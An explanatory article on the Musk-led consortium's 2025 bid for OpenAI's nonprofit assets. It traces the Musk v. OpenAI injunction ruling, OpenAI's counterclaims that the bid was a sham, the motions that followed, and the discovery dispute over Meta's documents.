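# The Musk consortium's bid for OpenAI in the Musk v. OpenAI lawsuit

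## The lawsuit, the offer and Musk's promise to withdraw it

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.375 billion, usually rounded to $97.4 billion, for the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the Delaware nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. Musk was then suing OpenAI in federal court in Oakland, California, to stop it from restructuring. Six days before the offer, his lawyers had argued for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops a party from acting while a case is pending. The offer never led to a sale, but OpenAI's lawyers cited it as evidence against Musk and then brought a counterclaim over it. It came up again when the case went to trial in 2026. The jury found against Musk and the court affirmed the verdict, according to OpenAI's page on the dispute.

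### The parties and the planned restructuring

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a charity for AI research, and Musk gave it more than $44 million. He left the board in February 2018 after a fight over who would control a proposed for-profit arm. OpenAI's board then created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. According to counterclaims filed in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap, anything beyond the cap went to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The charity's value to a buyer lay in its legal control over OpenAI. It had only two employees and $22 million in cash and other assets, the New York Times reported in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025).

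By late 2024, Altman and the board were working on a more conventional structure. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which can sell ordinary shares but must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' returns, and the nonprofit would swap its old interest for shares. Under the February 2025 plan, the nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and lost control, according to Silicon Republic's *Musk says he'll withdraw OpenAI bid if it doesn't go private* (2025). The New York Times' *Elon Musk Says He Will Drop OpenAI Bid* (2025) reported, based on documents, that the latest funding round gave OpenAI less than two years to move control away from the nonprofit, or the investors' money would turn into debt.

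Musk calls this plan a "conversion" of a charity into a business. OpenAI rejects the word because the nonprofit would still exist and be very rich. OpenAI is right about that, but the charity would have given up control, which was the thing worth buying.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed again in federal court in August. By the time of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, were asserting twenty-six claims against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and its affiliates, Microsoft and others. The claim most relevant to the bid is breach of charitable trust, in which Musk alleges that he gave his money for a stated charitable purpose and that OpenAI then abandoned it. On 29 November 2024 he asked for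 an injunction that would, among other things, have barred OpenAI from furthering the conversion or "transferring any material assets" during the case.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 February 2025. *Elon Musk says he will be irreparably harmed if OpenAI isn't stopped* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) reports that she called Musk's claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" and wondered why anyone would hand over tens of millions "on a handshake". She also thought it plausible that Musk was telling the truth, and said he would have to take the stand. Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) reports that she was likely to deny the injunction but was sure that "something is going to trial in this case". The judge reserved her ruling.

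### The letter of intent

Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer in the lawsuit, made the offer in a four-page letter of intent to OpenAI's board. Toberoff (2025) wrote on behalf of xAI, Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Emanuel Capital Management, Eight Partners VC "and others". Musk's name is not in the letter. The consortium proposed to acquire "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc. for approximately $97.375 billion, which it expected to pay entirely in cash. In valuing the assets, it assumed that the nonprofit owned and completely controlled its for-profit entities, as OpenAI had publicly represented. The buyers therefore expected to gain control of the business by buying the assets of a charity with two employees.

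The letter bound the buyers to very little. They had made only a "limited review of selected financial and other information", and the purchase depended on a later definitive agreement and on an investigation of OpenAI's affairs "satisfactory to Buyer in its sole discretion", including an audit and a review of its financial projections. In the letter's only sentence on financing, the buyers said they would not make the closing conditional on borrowing from third parties, so they could not back out because a loan fell through. Toberoff did not state in the letter where the $97 billion would come from.

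The board was to countersign and then give the buyers access to "any assets, facilities, equipment, books, and records" and, on reasonable request, to staff. Investigation before a purchase is normal, and the letter describes it as customary. It is more of a concern here because one of the named buyers is a direct competitor, which could inspect OpenAI and then decide not to buy.

Mathews (2025), in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI*, described 10 May as the deadline for OpenAI to accept or reject. More exactly, it was the last day on which the letter could still be in force. The letter would lapse earlier if the buyers received a written refusal, and that is what happened. Altman had turned the offer down on social media the day it became public. On 14 February the board rejected it unanimously; its chairman, Bret Taylor, called it Musk's "latest attempt to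 disrupt his competition", as Metz (2025) reported. The same day OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt wrote to Musk's lawyer that the proposal "is not in the best interests of OAI's mission and is rejected", according to Spectrum News 13 (2025). On the letter's own terms that ended the offer, four days after it began. (OpenAI's April pleading gives the date of the rejection as 14 February 2024, a misprint.)

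### Why a price mattered

A charity's directors can transfer its assets to private owners only if the charity receives fair value for them, and state attorneys general can check that it does. OpenAI's plan needed approval from the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, Fortune reported. California's attorney general had already asked the company how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, The Markup (2025) found. Delaware's attorney general had told Gonzalez Rogers's court that she was investigating, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). When nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, California regulators demanded new independent foundations, funded through "a full and fair valuation" of what the charities had owned. A coalition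 of nonprofits and labor leaders later cited that precedent in its *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust*.

Nobody had put a value on the nonprofit's assets, and there is no market for a charity's control of an AI company. The Wall Street Journal's *Unsolicited offer complicates Sam Altman's plans to convert OpenAI* reported OpenAI's position that the nonprofit would receive full value in the form of its stake. But OpenAI's side would be proposing the figure. Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025) reported that in early January 2025 Toberoff had asked both attorneys general to have the assets put out to competitive bidding, so that a market would set the price. A month later his clients bid without waiting for an auction, and he announced that they would match or exceed any higher bid.

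An outside bid can set a floor on what the nonprofit should accept. If OpenAI had then proposed to compensate the nonprofit with shares worth $50 billion, an attorney general could have asked why the charity should accept about half of the $97.4 billion in cash that the consortium had offered. Without that competing offer, a valuation expert could have defended the lower figure with a model. Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025) described a widespread view that the offer was a gambit to put a higher price on the assets and so make Altman's plan harder to carry out. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, similarly said in *Emergency pod* that the bid would push OpenAI up to the $100 billion level "so that if they succeed, it won't be on the cheap".

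How firm a floor it was is another matter. Andy Nussbaum, counsel to OpenAI's board, maintained that the bid "doesn't set a value", as Xinhua's *Elon Musk to withdraw bid for OpenAI* (2025) reported. He had a point. An offer is good evidence of value only if the buyer can pay and means to, and this one was non-binding and came from a competitor with a reason to want the price high. Yet in April OpenAI's lawyers complained that the bid was an effort to raise the floor artificially and had already caused confusion. If it carried no information about value, it should not have been able to do much to the floor. OpenAI evidently worried that regulators or investors might take the number seriously anyway. (Its lawyers also alleged that the whole offer was a sham.)

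### The two filings of 12 February

On 12 February, with the injunction still undecided, OpenAI's lawyers asked the judge to add the letter to the record. (Her order dates the request to the 13th.) They pointed out that Musk had been telling the court that OpenAI's assets could not be "transferred away" for "private gain" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $97.4 Billion OpenAI Bid in Court Filings*, 2025), yet he now proposed to transfer all of them to himself and his private investors. They concluded that the offer was "an improper bid to undermine a competitor" (quoted in Tong's *OpenAI says Musk's takeover bid contradicts his lawsuit against it*, 2025).

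Musk's lawyers replied the same day. They argued that the offer was "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction because it would matter only if the judge refused the injunction and OpenAI then carried out its conversion with approval from the tax authorities and both attorneys general. Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk's $97 billion offer for OpenAI's assets* noted how odd it was that Musk wanted the judge to ignore his bid while OpenAI, which had refused it, wanted her to read it. The lawyers also promised that Musk would withdraw the bid if the board would preserve the charity's mission and formally agree "to take the 'for sale' sign off its assets by halting its conversion". "Otherwise, the charity must be compensated by what an arms-length buyer will pay," they wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Musk says he'll withdraw US$97.4 billion bid for OpenAI*. An arm's-length buyer has no ties to the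 seller, so the price comes from real bargaining.

Musk's two positions are compatible if he argues them as alternatives, as lawyers often do. He would argue that the assets must stay where they are, but that if the court and the regulators let them go, the charity must get the market price, and that his consortium is a ready buyer. His side had already used this conditional form before 12 February. Value The Markets' *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* records Toberoff's press statement from the day of the bid, which said that if Altman and the board "are intent on becoming a fully for-profit corporation", the charity must be fairly compensated.

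The letter of intent contains no such condition. The consortium offered to buy everything whether or not OpenAI went through with its restructuring, so even a board that wanted to keep the nonprofit structure could have signed it. The offer also conflicted with Musk's own motion, because an order against "transferring any material assets" would have stopped the board from completing a sale to the consortium. Musk was asking a judge to forbid a transaction that his consortium was asking OpenAI to accept in the same week, though his lawyers could fairly answer that the offer mattered only if the injunction failed.

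The trust claim makes the bid harder to defend. If moving charitable assets into private hands is the wrong, a sale to xAI and a group of investment firms looks like the same wrong, whatever the price. The Hill's *Musk will drop OpenAI offer if it remains a nonprofit* (2025) reported Musk's statement that OpenAI should return to being an open-source, safety-focused "force for good", but nothing in the letter would have held the buyers to that. Musk could argue instead that the cash would replace the assets and the charity would use it to carry on its mission. That argument is stronger, but it is very close to OpenAI's own defence of the restructuring, with cash instead of shares. Once both sides accept that a fair price makes a transfer acceptable, they are arguing only about the price, and a court can usually settle that with money later. This was awkward for Musk because he was seeking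 a preliminary injunction, which requires a harm that money cannot put right.

### The order of 4 March

Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on 4 March 2025. To get one, a plaintiff must show that he is likely to win, that he is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest. Three of the four requests had little to do with the bid. xAI relied mainly on news articles to support its claim that OpenAI's investors were pressured not to fund competitors, and she gave the articles little weight. The two people Musk accused of linking the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft had both left OpenAI's board before he raised the issue. Musk and Zilis had no standing to sue over self-dealing because they were no longer members of the nonprofit.

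The charitable trust claim was much closer. Musk had no contract or gift document, only emails and social media posts. In a September 2017 email, he refused to keep funding OpenAI without a firm commitment that it would stay a nonprofit, and Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but weighed them against evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chance of success "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

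If a trust did exist, though, nearly all the other considerations, including the balance of equities, would favour Musk. The judge agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does "significant and irreparable" harm. She therefore offered an early trial on this claim, and possibly the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025, with the rest of the case on hold. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028.

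The judge's order mentions the bid only in a footnote. She let OpenAI add the letter to the record but called the request moot. She wrote that Musk had failed to meet his burden regardless of the offer, so the court "need not consider" it, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm".

The ruling therefore did not rest on the bid, and the judge had signalled it at the hearing, before the bid existed. Her remark still matters because, on the one point she addressed, she agreed with OpenAI. She did not explain why, but presumably she reasoned that someone willing to see the assets go for $97.4 billion has named a sum that would repair the loss. That weakens the claim of harm to Musk. It less clearly weakens the claim of harm to the public, which she described in the body of the order, because one donor's willingness to accept a price does not settle what the public is owed.

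### What became of the condition

The board rejected the offer two days after Musk made his promise, without agreeing to halt OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, so he no longer had a bid to withdraw.

On 5 May 2025, however, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, though the for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman attributed the change to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general; he did not credit Musk. The lawsuit and the bid may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general had powers over the plan that Musk lacked. It is arguable whether the change would have met Musk's condition for withdrawing the bid, because the charity kept control but the business still became a more ordinary company. Musk was not satisfied. When OpenAI announced the completed recapitalisation on 28 October, with Microsoft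 holding 27 percent and the nonprofit still in control, Toberoff responded that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

The figure circulating for the nonprofit's planned stake when the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to the plan was $100 billion. This was the estimated value of shares the nonprofit would hold while also keeping control of OpenAI. The consortium was offering cash for everything the nonprofit owned, including that control, which would have left the charity with a large sum of cash and no say over OpenAI. The $100 billion therefore leaves out much of what the consortium wanted to buy, and it is not evidence that Musk had forced the price up to his level or that his offer had been about right.

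The value of shares also changes with the company's valuation. At the time of the bid, OpenAI's last valuation was $157 billion, and it was negotiating a new funding round at around $300 billion. A stake of fixed size could therefore have nearly doubled in value between the two rounds without any outside bid. The consortium's price was 62 percent of the old valuation and about a third of the new one.

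## OpenAI's counterclaim that the bid was a sham

On 9 April 2025, five weeks after the judge refused Musk's request for an injunction, OpenAI filed a counterclaim (a defendant's claim against the plaintiff in the same lawsuit). In February, its lawyers had cited the bid as evidence against Musk. Now they alleged that the bid was itself unlawful, a fake offer meant to disrupt a competitor. The nonprofit and two of OpenAI's operating companies brought the counterclaim against Musk and xAI, but not against Toberoff or the investment firms in the consortium.

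OpenAI's claim that the bid was a sham is in tension with its earlier argument that the bid weakened Musk's claim of irreparable harm. The earlier argument works only if Musk meant the price he offered, and a sham bid is poor evidence of what he thought the assets were worth. By April this tension mattered little to OpenAI, because it had already defeated the injunction.

### The facts OpenAI alleged

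OpenAI cited no email or testimony in which Musk admitted that he did not want the assets. Its lawyers relied on circumstantial evidence, starting with the timing. The bid came six days after the injunction hearing, while OpenAI was raising money and its board was considering the restructuring and talking to both attorneys general. The dates are well established, and the lawyers inferred from them that Musk timed the bid to do the most damage. But a sincere buyer would also have had to bid before the restructuring changed what was for sale.

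OpenAI also alleged that Toberoff gave the letter of intent to the Wall Street Journal before it reached the board, and that the story made the front page. OpenAI is well placed to know when its board received the letter. Going to the newspapers first is a strange way to win over a board, though hostile bidders sometimes do it to pressure directors.

As OpenAI pointed out, the letter contains no evidence of financing. That is a weakness in a $97 billion offer, even if buyers often send a non-binding letter before they line up the funds. OpenAI's objection to the price is harder to assess. Toberoff had written that the buyers based it on OpenAI's "historical financial results" and "projections". OpenAI replied that it had never published its projections or given them to Musk or the other named investors, and that none of the investors had studied the business. OpenAI knows what it gave the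 investors but not what they had learned elsewhere. OpenAI itself says that Musk's personal lawyer had obtained confidential company documents in 2023.

OpenAI called the backers "close confederates" of Musk, some with large stakes in Tesla, SpaceX, X and his other companies. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence that the bid was a sham, because people who have made money with an entrepreneur are the obvious people to fund his next deal, whether or not it is genuine.

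The closest thing to direct evidence of the bid's purpose came from one of those backers, Ron Baron, whose firm Baron Capital was among the named buyers. According to OpenAI, when CNBC asked him about the bid on air, he became flustered, admitted that he had done very little work on it and had not followed it closely, and said he had committed only $5 million. He first described this as a personal commitment, although the letter named his firm. The amount was about 0.005 percent of the $97.375 billion bid. This suggests that at least one buyer was contributing his firm's name more than its capital. It does not show that the consortium lacked the rest of the money, because its leader could have put in most of it himself.

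According to OpenAI, Baron then suggested that the point of the bid was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at the company. The interview was a public broadcast, but OpenAI's lawyers quoted only those few words and paraphrased the rest. They added that the pitch to Baron had "plainly" come from Musk, which is an inference. The word "discovery" is also ambiguous. In a lawsuit it means the stage at which parties must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, but an investor might use it loosely for the inspection that precedes a purchase, which the buyers had requested in their letter of intent. If Baron meant that the buyers wanted to look inside OpenAI without planning to buy it, the remark is very damaging. Even then, it points to a purpose that OpenAI left out of its legal claim, where the lawyers listed harm to fundraising, the restructuring, the valuation of the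 assets and relations with investors, employees and software developers, but not access to confidential information.

OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke, with $97.4 billion referring to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. The only source it cited was an opinion column in the Guardian. The price in the letter was $97.375 billion, so the digits 974 appear only after rounding. Many people also took Musk's earlier offer of $54.20 a share for Twitter as a cannabis joke. But he bought Twitter at that price, so a joke in the number would not show that the OpenAI bid was insincere.

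OpenAI stated some of these points more strongly in the legal part of its pleading than in the factual part. Baron's admission that he had done little work became an admission that no valuation analysis supported the bid, and the columnist's theory became the only "discernible basis" for the price. OpenAI also quoted journalists who had called the bid a "spoiler" and a "wrecking ball", but they were outsiders guessing at Musk's motives within two days of the offer.

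### Unfair competition

OpenAI brought its main claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. OpenAI alleged that the bid was both unfair and fraudulent, and each allegation requires different proof.

Under its unfairness theory, OpenAI alleged that Musk meant to weaken its ability to raise funds and compete, and so improve xAI's position in the young AI market. Its lawyers called this an "incipient violation" of antitrust law, or at least a violation of its policy and spirit. That wording follows the test that California's Supreme Court set in 1999 for disputes between competitors. The test is demanding because OpenAI would have to show that a four-day offer threatened harm to competition in the market as a whole, not just to OpenAI. Its pleading offers little on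 that point beyond the assertion that the bid threatened to reduce lawful competition.

It is also unclear who was hurt. OpenAI complained that Musk had artificially raised the floor for valuing the nonprofit's assets. A higher floor is bad for investors who want the nonprofit to accept a smaller stake, but it could be good for the nonprofit, which is one of the three parties bringing the claim. OpenAI would answer that a false price helps nobody if it deters investment that the charity's mission depends on. That may be right, but the claim would then depend on whether the bid deterred any investment.

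Under its fraud theory, OpenAI alleged that Musk deceived members of the public into thinking that he wanted to buy the assets for $97.375 billion, when he actually wanted to disrupt the company. This theory depends on his intent. If he would have completed the purchase had the board accepted, he did not deceive the public, however much trouble the offer caused. The unfairness theory might still succeed if he was found to be only half serious, because a company can make a genuine offer partly to hurt a rival.

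A private plaintiff under the UCL must also have lost money or property. OpenAI pointed to the cost of advisers and the time its employees spent on the bid. Before voting, the board had commissioned legal and financial analyses and taken briefings from senior staff. OpenAI also alleged that it had recognised the bid as a feint. The best explanation for why it still spent so much on the bid is that directors of a charity have to consider a $97 billion offer properly, even when they doubt that it is real.

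For this claim OpenAI sought restitution, interest and an injunction against further unfair or fraudulent practices. The statute does not allow ordinary damages. Restitution returns what the defendant took from the plaintiff, but OpenAI's money had gone to its own advisers, not to Musk, so the injunction was the remedy that mattered. To justify it, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk was likely to do something similar again. They described the bid as the latest episode in a "years-long campaign of harassment" that included his support for a pause in AI development, a demand for company records, attacks posted on X and the state lawsuit he had dropped. News reports tended to lead with the harassment, but in the claim itself the unlawful practice is the sham bid, and the earlier episodes mainly show motive and the risk of repetition.

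### Interference with business relationships

OpenAI's other claim was for interference with prospective economic advantage, the civil wrong of disrupting someone's likely future business. A plaintiff can recover damages for it, which the UCL does not allow. The plaintiff has to prove that it had a relationship with a third party that would probably have brought it a benefit, that the defendant knew of the relationship and disrupted it through intentional acts, that those acts were wrongful apart from the disruption, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss as a result.

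OpenAI named its relationships with investors, employees and customers, but it did not identify any investor who hesitated, employee who left or customer who went elsewhere. Musk's knowledge of the relationships is easy to show, since he almost certainly knew that OpenAI had investors and staff, and its fundraising was in the news.

Disruption is much harder to prove. OpenAI alleged that the bid made its relationships with investors "more costly and burdensome" and "may ultimately" raise its cost of capital, so part of the harm had not yet happened. It alleged disruption to employees and customers only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct knowledge. This is a little surprising, since OpenAI should have direct knowledge of its own staff. OpenAI had also announced $40 billion of new funding at a $300 billion valuation nine days before it filed. It could still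 argue that the bid made the money more expensive or slower to raise, but it would need to show by how much.

The interference claim requires a separate wrong because companies routinely try to win investors and customers away from each other, and the law does not punish them for succeeding. To meet this requirement, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Musk's conduct was an unfair and fraudulent business practice under the UCL. They cited no other wrong, so if the UCL claim fails because the bid was neither unfair nor fraudulent, the interference claim as pleaded fails too.

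This structure made sense for OpenAI because an interference claim allows damages but requires a separate wrongful act, which a violation of the UCL could supply even though the UCL itself doesn't provide damages. OpenAI asked for damages in an amount to be proved at trial, without giving a figure for its loss. It also asked for punitive damages, on the ground that Musk had acted with malice, and another injunction. To support the injunction, it alleged a risk of irreparable harm, which Musk had failed to establish against OpenAI a month earlier.

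### Musk's motion to dismiss

In early May, Musk's lawyers moved to dismiss both counterclaims. A party making this kind of motion argues that it would not be liable even if the alleged facts were true.

Musk's lawyers relied on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine and California's litigation privilege. The doctrine, named after two US Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, shields people from liability for petitioning the government, even when they do it to hurt a competitor. Petitioning includes lobbying officials and filing lawsuits. The litigation privilege protects statements made during a lawsuit or closely connected to one, so that parties and witnesses can speak without fear of being sued. MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025) quotes the motion's argument that communications with officials and opposing counsel are "lawful, justified, and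 protected" under both.

That argument works well for Musk's letters asking the attorneys general for an auction, because those were plainly petitions. But OpenAI had mentioned the letters as background and sued over the bid, and an offer to buy a private organisation's assets is not obviously a petition to anyone. Musk's side could argue that the bid and the letters belonged together, since his litigation lawyer had signed the offer and its price bore on a valuation that regulators might have to review. OpenAI had strengthened this argument when, to bring the counterclaims in Musk's lawsuit, it told the court that they arose from the same "transaction or occurrence" as his own claims. Still, a communication can arise from the same dispute as a lawsuit without being part of the litigation, and the privilege covers only statements that serve the litigation.

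Noerr-Pennington has an exception for "sham" petitions, but the word has a different meaning there than in OpenAI's claim about the bid. A petition is a sham if it is objectively baseless and the petitioner is using the government process itself, such as the cost and delay of a lawsuit, as a weapon. OpenAI alleged that Musk's offer was insincere, which could be true even if his lawsuit was well founded. Proving that the bid was a sham would therefore not bring OpenAI within the exception. OpenAI would not need the exception if the bid was never a petition. That was the easier argument, because the judge had already called Musk's chance of success on his charitable trust claim a toss-up, so the claim would be hard to show to be baseless.

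Mealey's, in *Musk* (2025), reported that Musk's lawyers also called the logic of the fraud theory "circular" and argued that it fell short of the federal pleading standard, which requires a party alleging fraud to set out the details. The circularity objection has some force if OpenAI was saying only that the bid was deceptive because it was a sham, and a sham because Musk meant to deceive. But OpenAI had also pleaded facts from which a court could infer intent, such as the missing financing and Baron's interview.

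As a fallback, Musk asked the judge to put the counterclaims on hold. She had by then set the early trial on the charitable trust claim for spring 2026, and a hold would spare that jury from deciding whether the bid was wrongful. OpenAI opposed both requests on 28 May. According to Reuters, it responded that the motion had "no grounding in facts" and that the counterclaims belonged in the expedited trial. OpenAI again argued that the bid had gone to the media before the board and was meant to create a media frenzy. The motion was about legal protections, so the remark about facts was mostly rhetoric. The emphasis on publicity was more useful, because it shifted attention from what Musk's lawyers had told officials and opposing counsel to what they had told the press.

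### The ruling of 12 August 2025

Gonzalez Rogers was by then losing patience with both sides. OpenAI had answered Musk's latest complaint with fifty-five defences, and Musk had asked her to strike them all or, failing that, sixteen of them. She struck sixteen in her *Order Granting in Part Motion to Strike* (2025), dated 29 July. She wrote that OpenAI had pleaded far too many, that Musk's side had "failed to take the high ground", and that she would not spend the court's time on "the parties' gamesmanship". That remark concerned the defences, not the bid, but OpenAI had evidently not persuaded her that Musk was the only litigant abusing the process.

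Two weeks later she denied Musk's motion to dismiss both counterclaims, as Swift (2025) reported in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*. The conduct at issue was the public sharing of the letter of intent. According to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025), she found that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk's promotion of the bid in the media because it was too far removed from courthouse advocacy.

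This fits the purpose of the privilege. Musk's lawyers had to be free to tell the judge about the offer and to argue over it with OpenAI's lawyers, but they did not have to tell newspaper readers about it to litigate the case. The allegation that the letter went to the Journal first therefore mattered legally. Musk would have had a much better claim to protection if Toberoff had sent the letter privately to OpenAI's lawyers as part of a settlement discussion.

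The judge found the counterclaims "sufficient" to go forward, according to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*. The bar is low at this stage because a judge takes the alleged facts as true, draws reasonable inferences in favour of the party that pleaded them, and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim. The ruling came before OpenAI had to produce an investor who had backed away or a witness to Musk's intentions, and before Musk could show where the money would have come from.

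The judge ruled only that Musk must answer the accusation of a "years-long harassment campaign". She did not decide whether the bid was a sham, whether the price was a joke or whether OpenAI had lost anything because of it. A hurried reader could take the opening sentence of Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI's Harassment Claim* (2025) to mean that she had found there was such a campaign.

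Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reported that in the same order she permanently dismissed three of Musk's claims, including two racketeering claims. The charitable trust claim remained on course for trial.

Musk had lost the argument for dismissal, but he got much of the delay he had asked for. Before the end of August, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI's requests for evidence about the bid would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The counterclaims were still pending a year later, when Musk filed his answer to their 127 numbered allegations (MLex, 2026, *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes*).

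## The search for evidence and the approach to Mark Zuckerberg

OpenAI's counterclaims survived the motion to dismiss on thin evidence: the timing of the bid, the publicity, the missing financing and a few words from a television interview. To win, OpenAI had to show what Musk would have done if the board had accepted. Without a confession, the best evidence would be who had agreed to pay, how much, and what Musk had told them the purchase was for. OpenAI also wanted to know whether he had coordinated with other AI companies, because a plan between rivals would fit a claim of unfair competition better than a stunt by one rival acting alone.

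The same evidence could help OpenAI defend itself. The early trial on the charitable trust claim was "phase 1" of the case. According to a later OpenAI filing quoted by Quartz, the court ruled on 9 July 2025 that discovery about the bid was relevant to phase 1 because the bid "may be inconsistent with Plaintiffs' phase 1 theories of liability". The court had applied the same reasoning to Musk's earlier efforts to fold OpenAI into Tesla or make it a for-profit.

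### Questions under oath and subpoenas

In a federal lawsuit, one party can send written questions, called interrogatories, to another, which must answer them under oath. Lawyers usually draft the answers and reveal as little as they can, so interrogatories are better for collecting names and dates than for learning what someone was thinking. A party can also demand its opponent's documents. OpenAI could use both tools on Musk and xAI, but not on the investment firms in the consortium, which were not parties to the case.

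A party to a lawsuit gets documents from an outsider by serving a subpoena, a demand that a court can enforce. The outsider normally has fourteen days to object, and if it does, it can withhold the documents until a judge orders otherwise. Judges must protect outsiders from undue burden, and they often ask whether the party could get the same documents from its opponent.

Musk told OpenAI that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was among the people he had communicated with about potentially financing the purchase, Metz and Wagner reported. Meenaktshi and Kalia wrote that he disclosed this in "sworn interrogations", almost certainly a slip for interrogatories. OpenAI made the answer public by paraphrasing it in a court filing of 21 August 2025. The paraphrase is probably fair, since Musk's lawyers had the original and could have corrected it. OpenAI also told the court that neither Zuckerberg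 nor Meta had signed the letter of intent.

Musk's answer was brief but useful to OpenAI, which had complained in April that the letter contained no evidence of financing. Musk had now said that he sought financing, and had named Mark Zuckerberg, who did not join the bid, as a possible backer he had approached.

### The subpoena to Meta

OpenAI served its subpoena on Meta on 18 June 2025, and Meta objected on 2 July. The two sides conferred four times without settling the matter. On 21 August OpenAI asked the court to order Meta to produce documents.

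OpenAI wanted Meta's communications with Musk, including any "reflecting discussions or coordination" between them. It also wanted documents about "any actual or contemplated bid to acquire OpenAI or any of its assets". That request covered Meta's contacts with other bidders and its internal messages and, as worded, would also have covered a bid that Meta had considered making alone. Finally, OpenAI asked for documents "concerning any actual or potential restructuring or recapitalization of OpenAI", but it had narrowed this request by the time the dispute reached the court.

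OpenAI argued that the messages would "shed light on the motivations for the bid" and described Musk and Meta as two of its most significant competitors. Its interest in Meta's internal messages makes sense given the Baron interview, from which OpenAI could only infer that Baron was repeating a pitch from Musk. If Musk had pitched the bid to Zuckerberg directly, and Zuckerberg had then described the conversation to a colleague, Meta might have a written account of what Musk said he was trying to do.

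Meta answered that it had never joined the bid, so its documents "can hold no evidence of 'coordination' with Musk". This doesn't follow, because two companies can discuss a plan, and even agree on parts of it, before one of them drops out. A company that turns down a proposal may also write down why. Not joining makes coordination less likely, but Meta's documents could still contain relevant evidence.

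Meta had a stronger argument when it said OpenAI should first ask the people who had made the bid. OpenAI could get Musk's messages to Zuckerberg from Musk, Meta said, "rather than imposing that burden on non-party Meta". It said OpenAI should ask the firms that joined the bid for their communications with Meta. Meta also called the request "overly burdensome", according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*. That objection carries more weight when OpenAI could get the same documents elsewhere, as it could with anything Musk wrote.

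Meta also claimed that any document the plaintiffs did not have was "not relevant", which would rule out the kind of internal note OpenAI hoped to find. Meta said it was "difficult to see" how any employee's communications could matter. That is surely right for most employees, whose opinions of the bid would reveal nothing about Musk's intentions, but a message recording what Musk had told Zuckerberg could reveal them.

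Reuters' *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025) reported on 27 August that Musk's lawyers had sided with Meta and asked the court to refuse OpenAI's request. They argued that Musk and xAI had already produced documents about the bid and that the rest was irrelevant to the current phase of the case. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents* (2025), OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted and that many of the communications about the bid had allegedly been oral. If that was true, it was OpenAI's best answer to the suggestion that it should get everything from Musk, because a phone call would leave no messages for him to hand over, but the person at the other end might have taken notes.

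### The magistrate judge's ruling

A magistrate judge handling discovery disputes in the case ruled against OpenAI and blocked further discovery into the offer. The judge held that the subject, including any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg, "must wait", as Koenig put it. The ruling implied that OpenAI could ask again when its counterclaims came up, but unless something changed, OpenAI would go into the 2026 trial without Meta's internal papers.

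The ruling seems inconsistent with the July order, in which the court had called discovery about the bid relevant to phase 1. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI needed different evidence for its defence than for its counterclaims. To argue in its defence that the bid contradicted Musk's case, OpenAI needed the letter of intent and Musk's own statements, which it could get from him. Meta's internal discussions were mainly relevant to why Musk had made the bid, which mattered far more to the postponed counterclaims.

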